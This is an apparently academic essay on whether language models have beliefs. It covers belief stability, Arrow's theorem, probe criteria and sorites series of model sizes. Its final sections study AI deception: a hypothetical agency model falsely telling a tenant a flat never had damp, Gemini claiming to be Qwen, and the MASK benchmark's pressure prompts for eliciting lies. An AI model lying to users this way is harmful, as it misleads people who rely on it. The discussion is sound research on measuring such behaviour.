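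Equally strong beliefs can also differ in stability. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) imagine a model that gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes its belief about Oslo more fragile. They measured a belief's stability by supposing, one at a time, the other statements that the model did not reject, and counting how often the belief survived. In 12 models, the strength of a belief typically explained less than half of the variation in its stability. Some of the rest may be measurement error, although different models tended to have unusually fragile beliefs about the same things.

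Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 questions about each of many cases, such as a patient who might have kidney disease, with some questions requiring a probability and others a decision. For the most capable models, a single number for each case predicted the answers well, and adding a second number brought no detectable improvement. This number represents how confident a model is about one case, not how far the model is a believer, so the result doesn't show that there is only one scale of believing. Two models could both be predictable in this way and still differ in accuracy or in how they respond to evidence.

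Schwitzgebel, in *How in between cases of belief differ* (2015), compares belief to extraversion, since most people are outgoing in some respects or settings and not in others. He worries that the comparison may fail because there is nothing wrong with being a partial extravert, whereas something has usually gone wrong with a person who only partly believes something. The difference is real, but it does not show that belief has a single scale. Health has several dimensions, and something has still gone wrong with a man who has a strong heart and diseased lungs.

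### Three systems with no overall order

Suppose testers score a chatbot, a car's navigation system and a dog out of 10 on three abilities. The scores are invented.

| | Tracking the truth | Consistency | Revision on evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| Navigation system | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| Dog | 4 | 6 | 9 |

A natural way to compare two systems is to ask which does better on most of the abilities. The chatbot beats the navigation system on truth and revision. The navigation system beats the dog on truth and consistency. The dog beats the chatbot on consistency and revision. These rankings form a cycle, so no overall order fits all three. The same thing can happen in elections, where it is known as Condorcet's paradox.

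The result also depends on how the testers count abilities. If they split the test of truth into two, one about places and one about people, and both rank the systems in the same order as the original test, truth counts twice. The chatbot still beats the navigation system, and the navigation system still beats the dog, but the dog and the chatbot now tie with two tests each. This removes the cycle, although the three systems have not changed.

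Even when a cycle rules out a ranking, there can still be a plain answer about whether each system is a believer. The linguist Galit Sassoon proposes that a person is healthy if she meets a certain standard in every respect, sick if she meets the standard for sickness in at least one, and intelligent if she meets the standard in a certain number of respects. If the standard in the example is 5, each system passes exactly two of the three tests. All three are then believers if two passes are enough, and none is if a believer must pass all three.

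### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that no method of combining voters' preferences meets a short list of reasonable conditions. D’Ambrosio and Hedden apply his theorem to multidimensional words, with dimensions in place of voters. For belief, let Vᵢ(x) be the score of system x on ability i. If there are finitely many abilities and at least three systems, no rule for ranking the systems overall meets all of these conditions:

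1. The rule uses only the order of the systems on each ability. It ignores the size of the gaps and does not compare scores on different abilities.
2. It ranks every pair of systems, possibly as equal, and if x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then x ranks at least as high as z.
3. It works for every possible combination of scores.
4. If Vᵢ(x) > Vᵢ(y) for every ability i, then x ranks above y.
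5. How x ranks against y depends only on the scores of x and y, not on those of any other system.
6. There is no single ability i such that x ranks above y whenever Vᵢ(x) > Vᵢ(y).

Majority comparison meets every condition except 2, which the cycle violates. A rule that ranked systems by truth alone, ignoring the other abilities, would violate only condition 6.

One could conclude that "closer to having beliefs" makes no sense as an overall comparison, and that we can compare systems only in particular respects. D'Ambrosio and Hedden find such a conclusion implausible for most multidimensional words, since people use them without trouble. They consider condition 4 almost indisputable, and think the best responses are to give up condition 1 or condition 2.

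### Weights, units and gaps

Without condition 1, we can add scores together. If wᵢ is the weight of ability i, then x ranks at least as high as y if and only if Σ wᵢVᵢ(x) ≥ Σ wᵢVᵢ(y). The totals for the three systems depend on the weights:

| | Equal weights | Truth counts double | Consistency counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 16 | 25 | 20 |
| Navigation system | 17 | 24 | 33 |
| Dog | 19 | 23 | 31 |

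Each system comes first in one column. To choose between the columns, we need to know how much each ability matters to belief and what makes a point on the truth test worth the same as a point on the consistency test. Exact weights can be criticized as arbitrary, just as exact degrees of truth can. D'Ambrosio and Hedden think several ways of combining the dimensions are usually admissible, so it can be vague, for example, which of two people is healthier.

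Multiplying the scores removes the need for a common unit, as long as zero means a complete lack of the ability. If the testers doubled every consistency score, every product would double and the order would stay the same. The products are 90 for the chatbot, 112 for the navigation system and 216 for the dog. But the testers still have to decide how much weight to give each ability, because they can raise an important score to a higher power. Cubing the truth scores before multiplying gives 7,290, 5,488 and 3,456, which reverses the order.

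The scores may also be of different kinds. The share of questions a system answers correctly is an exact number, but perhaps we can say only that one animal uses its information more flexibly than another, not by how much. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* discusses Anna Khmelnitskaya's theorem that plausible conditions on combining such scales cannot all be met.

The other option is to give up condition 2 and accept that some pairs have no ranking. On the strictest version, x ranks at least as high as y only if it does at least as well on every ability. None of the three systems then ranks above another, since each beats each of the others at something. D'Ambrosio and Hedden suspect that this leaves far too many pairs unranked. A thermostat may be more accurate about the temperature than a crow is about anything, but few people would conclude that the crow is no closer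 to having beliefs than the thermostat.

### Four criteria for language models

Instead of combining the scores, we can also describe a system by a *capacity profile*, which gives its standing on each of several belief-related abilities. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) offer what amounts to a profile for language models. They ask whether a model has an internal pattern of activity that marks sentences as true or false. Researchers look for such a pattern with a *probe*, a separate program that predicts whether the model takes a sentence to be true, using part of the model's internal activity but not the sentence itself.

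Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria, all of which a pattern can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

| Criterion | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The pattern is mostly right about things the model should know. | It marks "Penguins can fly" as true. |
| Coherence | It treats sentences with the same meaning alike, obeys logic and covers combinations such as "A and B". | It marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as false. |
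| Uniformity | It works in the same way for different subjects. | It separates true from false sentences about cities but not about numbers. |
| Use | The model relies on it in producing text. | Researchers reverse it and the model's answers stay the same. |

Accuracy is not enough, because a probe might have found a pattern for what scientists accept, which matches the truth on any list of settled facts. Some probes that scored over 80 per cent fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not". Coherence is not enough either, since what most Westerners believe, or what is true in some imaginary world, could be equally coherent. Requiring that the model use the pattern helps to exclude these alternatives, but this is hard to test because nobody understands in general what determines a model's output.

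Herrmann and Levinstein say that the better a pattern meets the criteria, the more helpful it is to think of it as belief-like, and they set no cutoff. This gives a clear ranking only when one pattern does at least as well as another on every criterion. Suppose one model has an accurate, coherent and uniform pattern that hardly affects its answers, while another has a pattern that controls its answers but works only for cities. The criteria describe how the models differ without settling which is closer to having beliefs.

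Herrmann and Levinstein include uniformity among their criteria partly because a pattern that differed from subject to subject would be hard for us to find and use. That is a good reason to want uniformity in a measurement, but it doesn't show that a model with a more uniform pattern is more of a believer. They expect better tools to reveal uniformity that current ones miss, yet inventing a better probe would not change how much of a believer the model is. They also accept that a model that tracked the truth piecemeal would in some sense have beliefs.

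They leave open whether stability over time should be a further criterion. Findings by Li and colleagues and by Dies and colleagues suggest that it would add information, since neither a model's current answer nor the strength of its belief determines how stable the belief will be.

### Profiles of conscious animals

Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, recommend describing an animal's consciousness with a profile of five dimensions: the detail of its perception, the richness of its good and bad feelings, how unified its experience is at one time, how well its experience is connected over time, and its awareness of itself. Elephants, for example, probably have much richer experiences of smell than humans do, but less detailed visual ones. Birch and colleagues think it barely makes sense to ask whether a human is more conscious than an octopus.

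They point out that it is hard to decide how finely to divide the dimensions. The richness of an animal's vision, for example, depends on how much it sees at once, how small a difference it can notice and how well it sorts what it sees into categories. A profile can list all of these, but any method that counts dimensions, such as majority comparison, will give different results depending on how they are divided.

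Birch and colleagues also require dimensions to be distinct, though they may be correlated. Truth and consistency are distinct, because a consistent system can be wrong about nearly everything. But they are not independent. Truths never contradict one another, so a system that was right about everything would also be consistent.

Their profiles describe only what form an animal's consciousness takes. Which animals are conscious remains a separate yes-or-no question. Profiling capacities for belief is harder, because the abilities listed are supposed to help decide whether a system has beliefs at all.

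### Everyday belief and the states that science looks for

Curry argues that the word "belief" covers two things. *Attitudes of belief* are what ordinary people attribute to each other and to animals. *Cognitive states of belief* are inner states that some scientists posit to explain how behaviour comes about. Curry's cats meowed one evening because they believed, wrongly, that it was dinner time. Curry thinks we can say this with confidence because the cats' dispositions fit our ordinary idea of what it is for a cat to believe it. Whether cats have cognitive states of belief is an open scientific question. The answer depends partly on definitions, such as whether a human and a moth can share the belief that the light is on if their inner states function very differently.

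If Curry is right, it may be a mistake to combine a score for behaviour with a score for inner mechanisms, because they bear on different questions. A dog could clearly have beliefs in the everyday sense while scientists remained unsure whether it had any in the other sense, but it would not follow that the dog was halfway to being a believer.

Curry also thinks that different species can believe the same thing in different *styles*. A hungry person complains in words, while a hungry cat whines and rubs against someone's legs. So two believers can have different profiles without one being more of a believer than the other.

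This distinction resolves some disagreements about animals but leaves borderline cases. Curry says a creature has an attitude of belief if its dispositions *sufficiently* fit our idea of that belief, and there is no exact threshold for sufficient fit. Defenders of cognitive states must likewise decide how closely an animal's inner states have to resemble ours.

### Why keep a yes-or-no question

Someone might propose that we stop asking whether things have beliefs and publish profiles of their abilities instead. For many scientific purposes this would be better, because a description of what a dog can remember and infer conveys much more than "the dog has beliefs".

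But some explanations and judgements need a yes-or-no answer about whether a person, animal or system believes something. "She took an umbrella because she believed it would rain" explains what two women did even if one is far more consistent than the other. A court may have to decide whether a man who took someone else's coat believed it was his own. Smolin and Wilder note that deceiving people means *knowingly* misleading them, so anyone who accuses a system of deception assumes that it has beliefs. In ethics, too, an animal's expectations can count as disappointed only if the animal has expectations.

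A profile alone cannot supply these answers, because it does not determine which profiles are good enough for a system to count as a believer. Adding more abilities to the list would not help. We also need a rule, such as counting a system as a believer if it passes any two of three tests.

Defenders of profiles can reply that the rule may vary with the purpose. An engineer predicting what a robot will do may care most about how it uses its information, while an editor consulting a chatbot may care most about accuracy. This reply is reasonable, but it means that two people with different purposes could disagree about whether the same system has beliefs without either being wrong. It is also little help to someone trying to find out whether a system has deceived anyone, since settling that already requires an answer about belief.

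### Several scales and the sorites

A word with one scale can be vague because nothing settles how far along the scale a thing has to be for the word to apply. A word with several scales can also be vague because nothing settles how to combine them. D'Ambrosio and Hedden treat these as separate sources of vagueness.

Suppose a baby's score for tracking the truth rises steadily from 0 to 10 during her first year, and her score for consistency does the same during her second. Suppose also that she has beliefs once the weighted average of the two scores reaches a certain standard. The table gives her age in months when it does.

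| | Standard of 4 | Standard of 5 | Standard of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth has three quarters of the weight | 6.4 | 8 | 9.6 |
| Equal weights | 9.6 | 12 | 14.4 |
| Truth has one quarter of the weight | 14.4 | 16 | 17.6 |

If the weights are equal and only the standard is unsettled, she is a borderline believer from 9.6 to 14.4 months. If the weights are unsettled too, the period is more than twice as long, from 6.4 to 17.6 months.

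Arrow's theorem is not a problem for this series, because the baby never gets worse at anything, so every sensible rule ranks her later stages at least as high as her earlier ones. The sorites argument remains, because agreeing on the order does not settle where in it beliefs begin. D'Ambrosio and Hedden make the same point about vague adjectives in general.

When a property has several dimensions, comparisons can also produce a new sorites argument. In D'Ambrosio and Hedden's example, Bill has excellent muscles and joints but a mediocre heart. He is compared with a series of versions of Suzy, whose muscles and joints are always somewhat worse than his but whose heart is slightly better each time. The first Suzy is less healthy than Bill and the last is at least as healthy, yet no single step seems to make the difference. One could build a similar series for belief by comparing the dog with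 a line of navigation systems, each slightly more accurate than the one before. "Taller than" does not normally give rise to such a series, because it depends only on height.

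## Language models of slightly different size as a sorites series

Engineers can copy a language model exactly, change one copy as little as they like, and ask both copies the same questions. By contrast, nobody can examine the woman's extinct ancestors or pause a baby's growth to test what she knows.

### Building the series

A language model's *parameters* are the numbers that determine which words it predicts after a given text. Training adjusts them. A *model family* is a group of models with the same basic design and similar training but different numbers of parameters. Dies and colleagues, for example, used three models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, all released on the same day in September 2024. They have 7.62, 14.80 and 72.70 billion parameters, so the second is almost twice as large as the first, and the third almost five times as large as the second. They also process text in different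 numbers of stages, or layers (28, 48 and 80).

These steps are far too big for a sorites argument, because nobody is tempted to say that if a model has beliefs, a model a fifth of its size must have them too.

Training provides a finer series, because it starts with random parameters and changes them slightly at each update. Engineers can save copies, called *checkpoints*, during training. In 2023 Biderman and colleagues released Pythia, a set of models with 154 checkpoints each, taken over 143,000 updates. Someone who saved the initial model and a copy after every update would have 143,001 models of the same size, from one that produces gibberish to one that writes fairly fluent English.

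Engineers can shrink a model gradually by deleting its parameters one at a time, setting each to zero. The largest of the three Qwen2.5 models would yield a series of about 72.7 billion steps, ending with a model whose output no longer depends on its input. Testing one model a second would take about 2,300 years. A model cut down to 7.62 billion parameters would probably work much worse than the Qwen2.5 model that Alibaba trained at that size, but engineers could retrain it a little after each deletion.

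Deleting one parameter usually makes almost no difference, but Yu and colleagues reported in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024) that removing a single parameter can leave a model with billions of them unable to produce sensible text. The series can still avoid a sudden jump if engineers shrink such a parameter towards zero in many small steps. In a standard design, the probabilities that a model gives to the next word vary continuously with its parameters, so for any given text, small enough steps change those probabilities as little as one likes.

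### Whether the full model is a clear believer

A model with no parameters left clearly has no beliefs, but the sorites argument also needs a clear believer, and it is controversial whether any language model is one. If even the full model has no beliefs, there may be no believers in the series and so no puzzle. If the full model is a borderline case, the series has no clear believer, but one can still ask where the borderline cases begin.

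In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) reply to three sceptical arguments, including the argument that a model trained only on text has no contact with the things the text is about. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine a very intelligent octopus that has never seen a tree, but taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. Bender and Koller think that when one islander describes a newly invented catapult, the octopus will not understand what it is. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about the octopus, but they point out that cats do indirectly cause text about cats, and that a barometer can represent a coming storm even though neither causes the other. Many models now also process images.

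Another argument is that models learn only to predict the next word and so are "stochastic parrots", which repeat patterns without understanding them. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that representing the world may be a good way to predict words. For example, some grasp of physics would help a model continue a physics textbook.

The third argument is that models have memorised a huge number of answers and rely on shallow shortcuts. The best evidence against this comes from a small model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. Using probes on the model's internal activity, they could tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When they altered this activity to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to match. They also left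 a quarter of the possible games out of its training, and the model did equally well on those. Other researchers have since suggested that it chooses moves by thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general principles, which makes it look less like a thinker.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world, but leave open whether they have beliefs and desires. Besides representation, most theories of belief require stable tendencies to act. Agents that write software seem to have such tendencies, since they make a plan, run tests and try something else when the plan fails. An agent like this can naturally be described as believing that a bug is in a certain file. But its goals come from a user's instructions, and its training may have produced a patchwork of tendencies rather than a coherent set of desires.

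They think instability may be the most serious problem. If a slight rewording of a question produces a very different answer, it is hard to say what the model believes. They suggest that each conversation might involve a different agent with its own beliefs, or that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the varying answers. The second suggestion is risky because one could explain away any inconsistency by supposing a hidden belief that the model's words do not express.

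Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue more directly that language models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. *Still no lie detector for LLMs* points out that merely asking a model what it believes will not settle the matter, since models sometimes make things up, but still considers the question "largely an empirical matter". Someone who thinks belief requires consciousness will disagree, but can still run the series for belief\*, which does not require it.

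Goldstein and Levinstein accept that a system can meet the conditions for representation to different degrees. Even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them slightly. They add that there may be no determinate fact about how closely a system's processing must resemble ordinary human reasoning for the system to count as representing anything. So those who argue that language models have beliefs need not think that belief starts at an exact size.

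### What changes with size

Experiments on belief in language models mostly compare released models, which are far apart in the series, so these experiments can reveal trends but not an exact boundary.

The simplest way to test the effect of size is to compare models of different sizes from the same generation of one model family. A comment under *How well do truth probes generalise* reports such a test on LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Probes trained to tell true statements from false ones on some subjects seemed to work better on new subjects in the larger models. This suggests that larger models represent truth more uniformly across subjects, but three sizes are too few to show whether the change is smooth.

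Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They applied probes to the models' main stream of internal activity and to single attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Large models were strongly sensitive to truth, and pushing their activity in the direction a probe had found reliably changed their behavior. Probes trained on varied data found directions that worked across subjects, but coherence was only moderate across the models. A model may therefore be closer to having beliefs by one criterion than by another. Mendozza and Søgaard think their results support attributing beliefs to models on some philosophical accounts, including a minimal form of functionalism.

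Smolin and Wilder looked at behaviour instead. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. They used each model's stated probabilities to predict its decisions, and its decisions to predict its stated probabilities. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order between 80 and 95 per cent of the time. Less capable models were much harder to predict.

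Some of the decisions posed the same problem in different words. Suppose a bet pays r points if a patient has kidney disease and loses one point if not. If p is the probability of disease, the expected gain is pr − (1 − p), which is positive when p is greater than 1/(r + 1). A bet that pays two points is worth taking above a probability of one third. A model that follows instructions should give the same answers when offered this bet as when told to screen every patient whose probability of disease is at least one third. The weaker models often screened patients under the rule at probabilities where they refused the bet. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest model, which weakens the objection from instability for models of that kind.

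The nine models included Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, but Smolin and Wilder ordered their results by a general index of capability, and the overall trend was upward. Because the models came from several developers and differed in training as well as size, the trend is better evidence about capability than about the number of parameters. Smolin and Wilder take an intermediate view of the weaker models. They say that early language models are not necessarily worth viewing as believers, but that less capable models can still usefully be described as having degrees of belief, though not ones that work exactly like probabilities.

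The researchers also asked whether beliefs belong to a model or to a single conversation with it. They gave Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 30 cases per area. Each model reasoned about each case five separate times, and was asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers about a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Two conversations with the same model may therefore differ far more in what they express than two neighbouring models in the series do.

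By contrast, Dies and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the stability of a model's beliefs and its number of parameters or layers. They tested models from four families, with between 3.21 and 72.70 billion parameters, on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. Some of the smallest models, including Qwen2.5 7B, had markedly less stable beliefs about medicines than larger models in their families, but this pattern did not hold in every family and was largely absent for the meanings of words. Stability depended more on the subject, typically averaging 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words on a scale from 0 to 1.

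They also counted beliefs, using a probe to sort test statements by whether the model took them to be true, false, or neither. The table gives the number of statements that each of the three Qwen2.5 models took to be true.

| Parameters | Cities | Medicines | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.62 billion | 644 | 707 | 627 |
| 14.80 billion | 629 | 710 | 620 |
| 72.70 billion | 627 | 685 | 617 |

The numbers hardly change across the three models, and the smallest has slightly more "beliefs" about cities than the largest. This does not show that all three are equally clear believers, because the researchers counted as a belief whatever the probe classed as true, and so assumed that there were beliefs to count.

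They checked their measure against behaviour by having a simulated user disagree with the models. In 10 of the 12 models for each subject, the less stable beliefs shifted more on average than equally strong but more stable ones. But the effect was clearly positive in only 11 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, so the evidence for a link with behaviour is only suggestive.

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's internal states lead to an answer. They might tell a model that an encyclopedia gives New York as the capital of France, then ask it for the capital. While the model reasoned, they copied its internal states into a second run of the same model and had that run describe what each copied state was about. If a state's description mentioned Paris, they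 counted that state in favour of Paris.

When nobody suggested a false answer, the true answer typically scored 0.61 higher than the false one in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.45 higher in Gemma 3 27B. After a plain false assertion, these differences fell to 0.21 and −0.35. They also shifted further toward the false answer when it came from an encyclopedia than when it came from an anonymous Reddit post. Strengthening the internal state for the answer a model had not chosen moved its final preference in the intended direction on 66.7 to 85.4 per cent of factual questions, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

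They obtained similar results with Qwen3 4B. But the three models come from three different families, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of size. The similarity shows only that a model with 4 billion parameters can have states that guide its answers in roughly this way. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues suggest that such capabilities may develop gradually, with a system meeting some criteria and failing others, which makes the system hard to classify with a yes or no.

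### Belief or mere acceptance

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues use "belief" for a state that guides the model's response, whether or not the model takes its content to be true. A model that answers "New York" because its instructions say the user is always right may be like an actor following a script. Philosophers call this kind of state *acceptance*. A lawyer planning a defence may accept that her client is innocent without believing it.

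Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that probes are too coarse to tell belief from acceptance. Both can influence what a system does, concern many subjects and be fairly coherent, so a representation could meet Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria without being a belief. But a belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. To tell which state a model is in, researchers must change the evidence and the stakes separately and see how its behaviour changes.

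Friedman and Duede borrow an argument from neuroscience. Someone who studied a single ostrich feather would never discover that birds fly. We have to see birds fly before we can ask what feathers contribute. Similarly, Friedman and Duede think researchers should observe models in many kinds of conversation, with different instructions, tools and earlier messages, before deciding what the models' internal states do.

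Some research has begun to do this. Smolin and Wilder varied the stakes as well as the wording, and Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues varied the reliability of the source. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked models to choose between two options and compared the feature each model named as most important with the one that best explained its choices. Goldstein and Levinstein are more hopeful about internal evidence, because researchers have complete access to a model's workings but less behavioural evidence than they have for people. The two approaches are compatible, since Friedman and Duede accept that studying a model's workings can be valuable once behaviour has shown what needs explaining.

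Their argument makes it harder to place any model in the series. If a probe gives nearly the same reading for two models, both may have beliefs or both may merely have acceptances. Better behavioural tests would help sort models that are far apart in the series, but they would not remove the sorites argument, because deleting one parameter normally changes a model's behaviour very little in any conversation.

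### Sudden abilities

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers debated whether language models gain some abilities suddenly as they get larger. If they do, one of these jumps might seem a good place to draw the line between models that have beliefs and models that don't.

Jason Wei and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. One of their examples was simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, and those with 13 billion or more did much better.

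Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps often come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a ten-digit answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
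|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 100% | 100% |

The first column rises steadily, but the second stays near zero and then jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92 per cent of the reported jumps on a large collection of tests appeared under two measures, neither of which gives partial credit. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic, the sudden improvement became gradual.

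The dispute continued in 2024, when Du and colleagues reported that on some tasks models do no better than chance until their average error in predicting text falls below a certain level, even when the scoring gives partial credit. The choice of measure therefore seems to explain many of the jumps, but perhaps not all. In 2026 Goldstein and Levinstein still cited emergent capabilities as evidence against the "stochastic parrots" view, but they need only the weaker claim that models can do things they were not explicitly trained to do, whether or not those abilities appeared suddenly.

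Even a real jump in a score need not mark the beginning of belief. A model that suddenly learns to add has gained one ability, and it may have represented cities and countries long before. Different abilities may also jump at different sizes, and someone would then have to explain why one matters more than the others. An apparent jump between two released models may also be a smooth rise, since nobody has tested the billions of possible models in between.

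A jump in performance would be better evidence of a natural boundary between non-believers and believers if it happened because the model had begun to work in a new way. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to do modular addition, the kind of sum in which five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. At first it memorised the examples, scoring 100 per cent on those and badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data it did well on new sums too, because it had learned a general method. But they found that this method had been forming gradually before the score on new sums jumped. There is also no obvious reason to say that a network that can only do these sums believes anything.

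### Two neighbouring models

Suppose model A is a borderline case from the middle of the deletion series. Model B is the same except that it lacks one more parameter, and no test anyone has tried has distinguished them.

A gradualist would say that neither model clearly has beliefs or clearly lacks them. If the parameter that B lacks did anything useful in A, B is very slightly further from having beliefs, but the difference is too small to matter. The gradualist would expect researchers to learn more by comparing A with a model that has a billion fewer parameters.

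For an epistemicist, each of the two models either has beliefs or lacks them, and they are almost certainly alike in this respect. But somewhere in the series, a model with beliefs must be next to one without. If the unclear region contains a billion steps and only one of them crosses the boundary, the chance that the step from A to B does so is one in a billion. Nobody could find out whether it does, even with a complete list of both models' parameters.

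A supervaluationist would say that model A has beliefs on some admissible standards and not on others, and that model B, which differs slightly in size, gets the same result as A on nearly all of them. The claim "A has beliefs and B does not" is superfalse, meaning false on every admissible standard, if no such standard separates the two models. If a few do, the claim is neither supertrue nor superfalse.

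In the series of 1,000 creatures, each creature was slightly more capable than the next, but in the deletion series, deleting a parameter sometimes improves a model. If an exact standard requires a model to answer consistently 90 per cent of the time, one deletion might lower a model's score from 90.01 to 89.99 per cent, and the next might raise it to 90.01 again. The model would stop being a believer and then become one again. Epistemicists may therefore have to accept that even a single exact standard could create many hidden boundaries in this series. Watson's idea that believers and non-believers are mixed together in the unclear region was hard to accept for the creatures, whose abilities change in only one direction, but it is much less strange here.

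## Lies and responsibility when belief is indeterminate

Whether a language model has beliefs matters when someone accuses it of lying. Suppose a letting agency uses a model that is a borderline believer to answer questions about its flats. The agency's records, which the model can read, show that one flat has had damp three times. A woman asks about the flat, and the model writes that it has never had damp. She moves in and spends £2,000 on treating the walls. She wants to know whether the model lied to her and who should pay.

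### Where the definition of lying needs belief

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition is that to lie is to tell another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. The statement need not be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, although he thinks the man is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be there, but the prisoner has still lied.

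The definition of lying mentions the speaker's belief only once, but its other parts seem to require beliefs too. On Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan's account, people make a statement only if they believe their words are standardly used to express it. A liar must also believe the listener can understand. And it is hard to see how anyone could intend to mislead a listener without some idea of how the listener will interpret the words.

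Many philosophers now deny that lying requires an intention to deceive. In one of Thomas Carson's examples, a witness gives false evidence because he is afraid of the defendant, although he doesn't expect or intend anyone to believe him. Don Fallis's *Lying and Deception* (2010) considers the suggestion that the usual definition, which requires an intention to deceive, still captures the lies that philosophers mainly care about. Fallis has defined lying as asserting what one believes to be false, so his definition still depends on what the speaker believes.

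Roy Sorensen defines lying more loosely, as asserting what one does *not believe*. By this definition, if something with no beliefs could make assertions, all of them would be lies, including "two and two make four". Sorensen could avoid this by saying that only believers can assert things. Otherwise it is better to require that a liar believes the statement to be false.

### Lies by a borderline believer

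Suppose there are two admissible standards for having beliefs. The letting agency's model believes that the flat has had damp on the lenient standard, but has no beliefs on the strict one. Suppose also that, if the model has beliefs, it meets the other conditions for lying.

| Statement | Lenient | Strict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lied. | True | False | Neither |
| If the model lied, it had beliefs. | True | True | Supertrue |
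| The model lied but had no beliefs. | False | False | Superfalse |
| The model believed what it wrote. | False | False | Superfalse |

So it is indeterminate whether the model lied, but "if it lied, it had beliefs" is supertrue, meaning true on every admissible standard. It is also determinate that the model did not make an honest mistake, because on either standard, it did not believe what it wrote.

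A borderline believer can never determinately lie, since on at least one standard it has no beliefs. It can still be determinate that a particular statement was not a lie. For example, if the model had written that there had been damp in the flat, it would not have lied on either standard.

An epistemicist would say that the model either lied or didn't, and that nobody can know which. A degree theorist who uses the standard rule for "and" would say that "the model lied" can't be truer than "the model has beliefs".

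### Believing, asserting and intending

Whether something has lied can be indeterminate for reasons other than doubt about whether it has beliefs at all. A man tells his wife that he posted a letter, although he half remembers leaving it on the table. He clearly asserts this and wants her to believe it, but it may be unclear whether he believes it is false. When someone in a totalitarian state recites a slogan that everybody knows is false, the speaker's belief is clear, but Jennifer Saul thinks it is unclear whether they vouch for the slogan in the way lying requires. When a dog whines at the door without needing to go out, it may be unclear whether it means to mislead its owner or has just learned that whining gets the door opened.

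It can be determinate that nobody lied even when two of the conditions for lying are indeterminate. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini then said it was Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it. The researchers think the instruction changed what the model believed, partly because "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. Gemini could also have been playing a part. Suppose nothing settles which description is right.

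| Description | Did it believe the statement was false? | Did it assert the statement? | Did it lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its belief changed | No | Yes | No |
| It was playing a part | Yes | No | No |

It is then indeterminate whether Gemini believed the statement was false and whether it asserted it, but on either description it did not lie. The usual rules for degrees of truth do not give this result, just as they do not make "the trout has beliefs and the baby does not" completely false. When the conditions for lying are unclear for unrelated reasons, there is usually a way to make them exact so that all of them hold, and it remains indeterminate whether there was a lie.

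### The MASK benchmark

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tried to measure how often language models lie, as opposed to how often they are wrong. They wrote 1,500 test cases, 1,000 of them public, each about a checkable fact such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. For most cases the test works as follows:

1. A *pressure prompt* gives the model a reason to say something false, for example in a press statement.
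2. In separate conversations, the testers ask about the same fact neutrally three times. If it is a yes-or-no matter, they also ask two related questions.
3. Another language model works out what each answer implies about the fact.
4. If the neutral answers agree with one another, they count as the model's belief B. The model has lied if its statement under pressure, S, differs from B.

If the model evades the question under pressure, or its neutral answers are inconsistent, the testers do not count a lie.

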